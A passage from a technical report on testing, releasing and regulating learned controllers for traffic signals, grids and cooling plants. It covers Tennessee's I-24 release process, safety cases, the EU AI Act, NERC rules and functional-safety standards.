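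On power grids, a learned controller can go through another stage before closed-loop control, in which it only advises human operators. A log of rejected suggestions would show where experienced staff disagree with the policy, though not which was right. Viebahn and colleagues reported in 2022 that even the best competition agents failed in more than 30% of test scenarios, which was good reason for such caution at the time.

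Staff running a policy in full operation need to know in advance which readings should make them withdraw it. Useful signs include the share of decisions that the filter overrides, the number of missing sensor readings, and any violation of a limit. If a new version is faulty, the obvious replacement is the previous one, unless engineers retrained the policy because a junction was rebuilt or a chiller replaced. In that case the previous version was trained for the old junction or chiller, and the fallback controller is safer, provided that someone has kept its settings up to date.

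### How Tennessee releases new software

The speed-limit system on I-24 has the best-documented release process of any learned controller in this field. Zhang and colleagues describe five separate environments for the software. Vanderbilt University has one for development, one for testing and one that mirrors the live system. The state's transport department has a demonstration environment and the live system itself. A new version goes through these steps:

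1. Developers debug it using live traffic data.
2. It runs in open loop in the testing environment for about a month, while the team monitors its behaviour.
3. In acceptance testing, the team connects it to the state's current traffic-management software and works through a checklist of expected responses.
4. It takes over the signs. The mirror at Vanderbilt helps engineers notice and fix disruptions quickly.

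The state's own software also checks each proposed speed limit against the rules before posting it, so an illegal limit would have to get past both this check and the mask and guards described earlier.

By December 2024, the team had completed this process for 16 releases. The releases included new functions, extra data feeds and refinements to the speed-limit algorithm, so they were not all retrained policies. If the count starts with the first decision software in September 2023, that is about one release a month.

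A month of testing covers about 20 weekday rush hours and nearly 6 million decisions, which is enough to find most everyday faults. However, a month in spring includes no ice storms, and drivers respond to the old version's signs throughout the test. The published description gives no numerical pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how badly a version would have to perform before the team rejected it.

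The project's main lesson came from its sensors arriving late. The new gantries and radar weren't available until June 2023 because of supply-chain problems and other construction delays, so the developers based their first algorithms on traffic simulations instead of field data. Castro and Barbour recommend that future projects wait until the devices and data are complete and validated before developing a model, or use data from devices already in service elsewhere.

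The evaluators also advise checking the data streams before collecting a baseline. A major update to the state's traffic-management software in September 2022 made some baseline data hard to access. Because of this and other data problems, the evaluators dropped several measures, including throughput and the time taken to detect incidents. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) passes these lessons on to other agencies and also recommends building simple dashboards early.

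This is good advice, especially for policies trained on recorded data, because a bad sensor corrupts their training. On I-24, the policy trained in simulation worked on the road after about two months in open loop, and the late sensors seem mainly to have delayed the project, so it doesn't show that developers must always wait. The stronger evidence for the advice is that better measurements would have prevented almost half of the policy's missed warnings.

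### A safety case for a policy that changes every month

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller claims that engineers can test. A list of completed tests is less useful because it doesn't explain why passing them shows that the system is safe enough.

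Suppose a city wants to retrain the policy for a group of traffic signals every month. The overall claim is that the junctions are no more dangerous than they were under actuated control. A simple version of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | After a monthly update |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens can't persist | Tests of the conflict monitor in each cabinet | Still valid |
| Every green meets its minimum, and nobody waits more than two minutes | Review and testing of the action mask | Still valid if the inputs and the list of actions are the same |
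| The fallback takes over if the policy fails | Practice handovers at each junction | Still valid, but one handover from the new version is worthwhile |
| The detectors work | Comparison with cameras or manual counts | Check monthly, even without an update |
| The training data are sound | Checks for faults, gaps and unusual events | Establish again |
| The policy handles rare conditions | A fixed set of simulated storms, closures and sensor failures | Establish again |
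| The policy works with live traffic | An open-loop run | Establish again |
| The tests catch bad versions | Trials with deliberately faulty policies | Still valid, but repeat after changing the tests |

The city therefore doesn't have to start again every month, and it makes sense to base as much of the safety case as possible on the parts that stay fixed.

The detectors are the weak point because several other claims depend on them. The eight claims therefore provide less protection than they would if they were independent. A single detector fault can disable the two-minute rule and corrupt the training data, and the open-loop run may not reveal the fault because the policy and its evaluators receive the same bad data.

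The last claim in the table also needs numbers. If engineers build 30 faulty policies and the tests reject all of them, the tests could still miss up to about 10% of such faults, by the rule of three. If the controller is retrained monthly and one version in 20 has a serious fault, the chance of releasing a faulty version is as high as 0.5% a month, or about 6% a year. The real risk could be higher, because the faults engineers invent may be easier to catch than those that training produces.

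A small group of junctions may have only a few serious crashes a year, so no version of the controller will be in service long enough to show that it prevents crashes. The city can evaluate the whole arrangement, including its update process, by monitoring crashes over several years, but the results will come too late to help decide whether to approve next month's version.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law with specific rules for systems that keep learning. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

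The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the preamble, a system intended solely for performance optimisation or automation has no safety function. But a component is also a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose, so a policy trained only to shorten queues could still qualify.

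The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain how to apply these rules. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Jones Day still expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use the guidelines as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act*, 2026).

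The European Commission's examples treat AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not software that analyses traffic flow without directly changing how traffic is managed. The electricity examples are less clear. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability. Yet the Commission also describes a system that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, and concludes that it has no direct safety function. None of the electricity examples covers the case that matters most here, a policy that switches lines or sets voltages itself.

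The draft also requires that the organisation using the system be designated by its government as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. McCann FitzGerald point out that the same system falls outside this category if an organisation without that status uses it. That is odd for traffic signals, because a badly controlled junction is just as dangerous to drivers whatever the road authority's legal status. The Commission published the draft seven weeks before lawmakers adopted the new definition, so the final version may differ.

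Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. They must also achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and monitor the system in service. For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 also requires developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The dead side-street detector described earlier creates this kind of risk.

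Before a high-risk system enters service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets these requirements. For road traffic and electricity, the provider does this without an outside inspector. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined and documented them in advance.

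A supplier could therefore include a plan for monthly retraining in its original documentation. The plan might fix the neural network's design, its inputs and actions, the period the data must cover, and the tests every version has to pass. Versions that followed the plan wouldn't need a new assessment, but a change outside it, such as letting the policy set pedestrian crossing times, probably would. A city that made a substantial modification itself would take on the provider's legal duties.

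This is a sensible way to treat periodic retraining, but it is hard to apply to online learning. The documentation has to explain how the system will continue to comply as it changes, but the Act doesn't limit how broad the planned range of changes can be or specify what evidence would show that every version within that range is safe.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation came into force six days earlier and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates are now:

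- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including road traffic and electricity supply
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under EU product law
- 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities.

Other systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, which could discourage updates. A private grid company with a learned controller in service by December 2027 can keep the exemption by leaving it unchanged. If the company retrains the controller, it may have to argue about whether the change was significant, and it has no earlier conformity assessment that covers planned retraining.

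### American rules and guidance

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's high-risk category for traffic and grid controllers. Existing rules apply to a controller's output, however it was chosen. For example, the traffic sign rule behind the I-24 action mask would apply whether a person, a rule-based program or a neural network chose the speeds.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, which become mandatory for US operators once the federal energy regulator approves them. Its TOP-001 standard requires transmission operators to make sure someone assesses the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. A policy that acted every five minutes could take six actions in that time, so an operator who gave it direct control would need to check each action for N-1 security, much more often than the standard requires.

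Another NERC standard, CIP-010, covers software changes on important grid control systems. Operators must authorise these changes and, for the most critical systems, test them first. The tests are meant to show that a change doesn't weaken cybersecurity controls, so a new policy could pass them and still make bad decisions about voltage.

NERC has also published an advisory white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. It presents these methods mainly as support for human operators, who remain responsible for the grid.

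In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The guidance asks operators to understand AI's risks, consider whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely.

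These principles support the staged approach and the use of fallback controllers, but they are voluntary and very general. An operator could follow all of them and still not know how long an open-loop test should last or how many overrides are too many.

### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a boiler before it overheats. It is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. It grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in continuous use, even the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

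Operating experience alone can't show that a policy that changes every month causes fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34 years for one controller.

The standard relies on operating records and also prescribes how engineers specify, design and test the software. These methods suit learned policies badly because nobody writes down a neural network's behaviour as requirements before training it. At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition recommends against using AI for fault correction and against software that reconfigures itself while running. The AI entry covers only fault correction, though people sometimes cite the recommendation as a ban on machine learning in safety systems.

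IEC 61508 gives more direct guidance on updates. Before modifying a system, engineers must analyse how the change could affect safety, then repeat the development process from the earliest affected stage. For a retrained policy, that would normally mean going back at least to the checks on the training data. A policy that learned continuously would need this analysis for every update, which is impractical.

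ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the ISO and IEC standards bodies, addresses AI and functional safety. It distinguishes between AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also considers how the AI is used, including whether it performs a safety function or only operates in the same system as one. The report contains no requirements, so a supplier can't certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been developing a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

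The practical way to use these standards is to keep the learned policy out of the safety function, so that the conflict monitor or protective relay, rather than the policy, has to meet the required SIL. This works only if the protective device is independent and covers the danger in question.

### How strict should approval be?

Even a small change to a controller's neural network can change how the controller acts in situations the engineers weren't thinking about, which is a reason to repeat the full set of policy tests after every update. Drivers and electricity customers also can't opt out of a bad version, and a faulty update can reach every junction or substation on the same day, whereas a worn-out relay usually fails alone.

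The case against is that slow or expensive approval keeps outdated policies in service. If engineers retrain every $T$ months and approval takes $L$ months, the newest data behind the policy in service have an average age of

$$L + \frac{T}{2}$$

With monthly retraining and one month of tests, the average lag is a month and a half, while with yearly retraining and three months of approval, it is nine months. A chiller can get dirty and be cleaned in those nine months. Expensive approval also encourages operators to save up changes and release them together, which makes it harder to find the cause when something goes wrong.

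The I-24 project suggests that frequent updates and thorough testing conflict less than they seem to. Its team averaged roughly one release a month while testing each for about a month, because the old version could stay in service while engineers tested the new one. The conflict becomes serious only if the system changes faster than anyone can test it. BCOOLER retrained every day, so a month of testing would have left each version 30 retrainings out of date before it entered service.

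When equipment changes suddenly, the operator can use the fallback controller until a new policy is ready. In a cooling plant, the extra energy used is small enough to justify waiting for a proper test. BCOOLER saved 9–13% of energy, so a month on the old rules would waste about 1% of a year's energy use. If the learned policy prevents accidents or blackouts, switching it off also reduces safety, but an operator would need good evidence of that benefit before using it to justify a quicker approval.

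None of these laws, standards or guidelines provides a usable approval test for online learning. The EU's rule on changes planned in advance comes closest, but it leaves the evidence to the provider. A workable test would have to cover every version of the policy that learning might produce. Engineers could approximate this by replacing the policy with one trained to cause as much harm as possible and checking whether the filter, protective devices and fallback still kept the system within its limits. Damare and colleagues did something similar when they substituted a controller that kept raising the voltage.

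If even a hostile policy couldn't cause a given kind of harm, there would be little reason to repeat that part of the approval after each update. For stability, the voltage controllers with a limited slope meet a stricter version of this standard, because their proof covers every response they could learn, provided that the grid model is right. A cooling plant with hard limits in its local controllers might meet the standard for water temperature. A transmission grid probably wouldn't meet it, because a hostile policy could combine individually permitted switching actions to leave the grid one fault away from a blackout.
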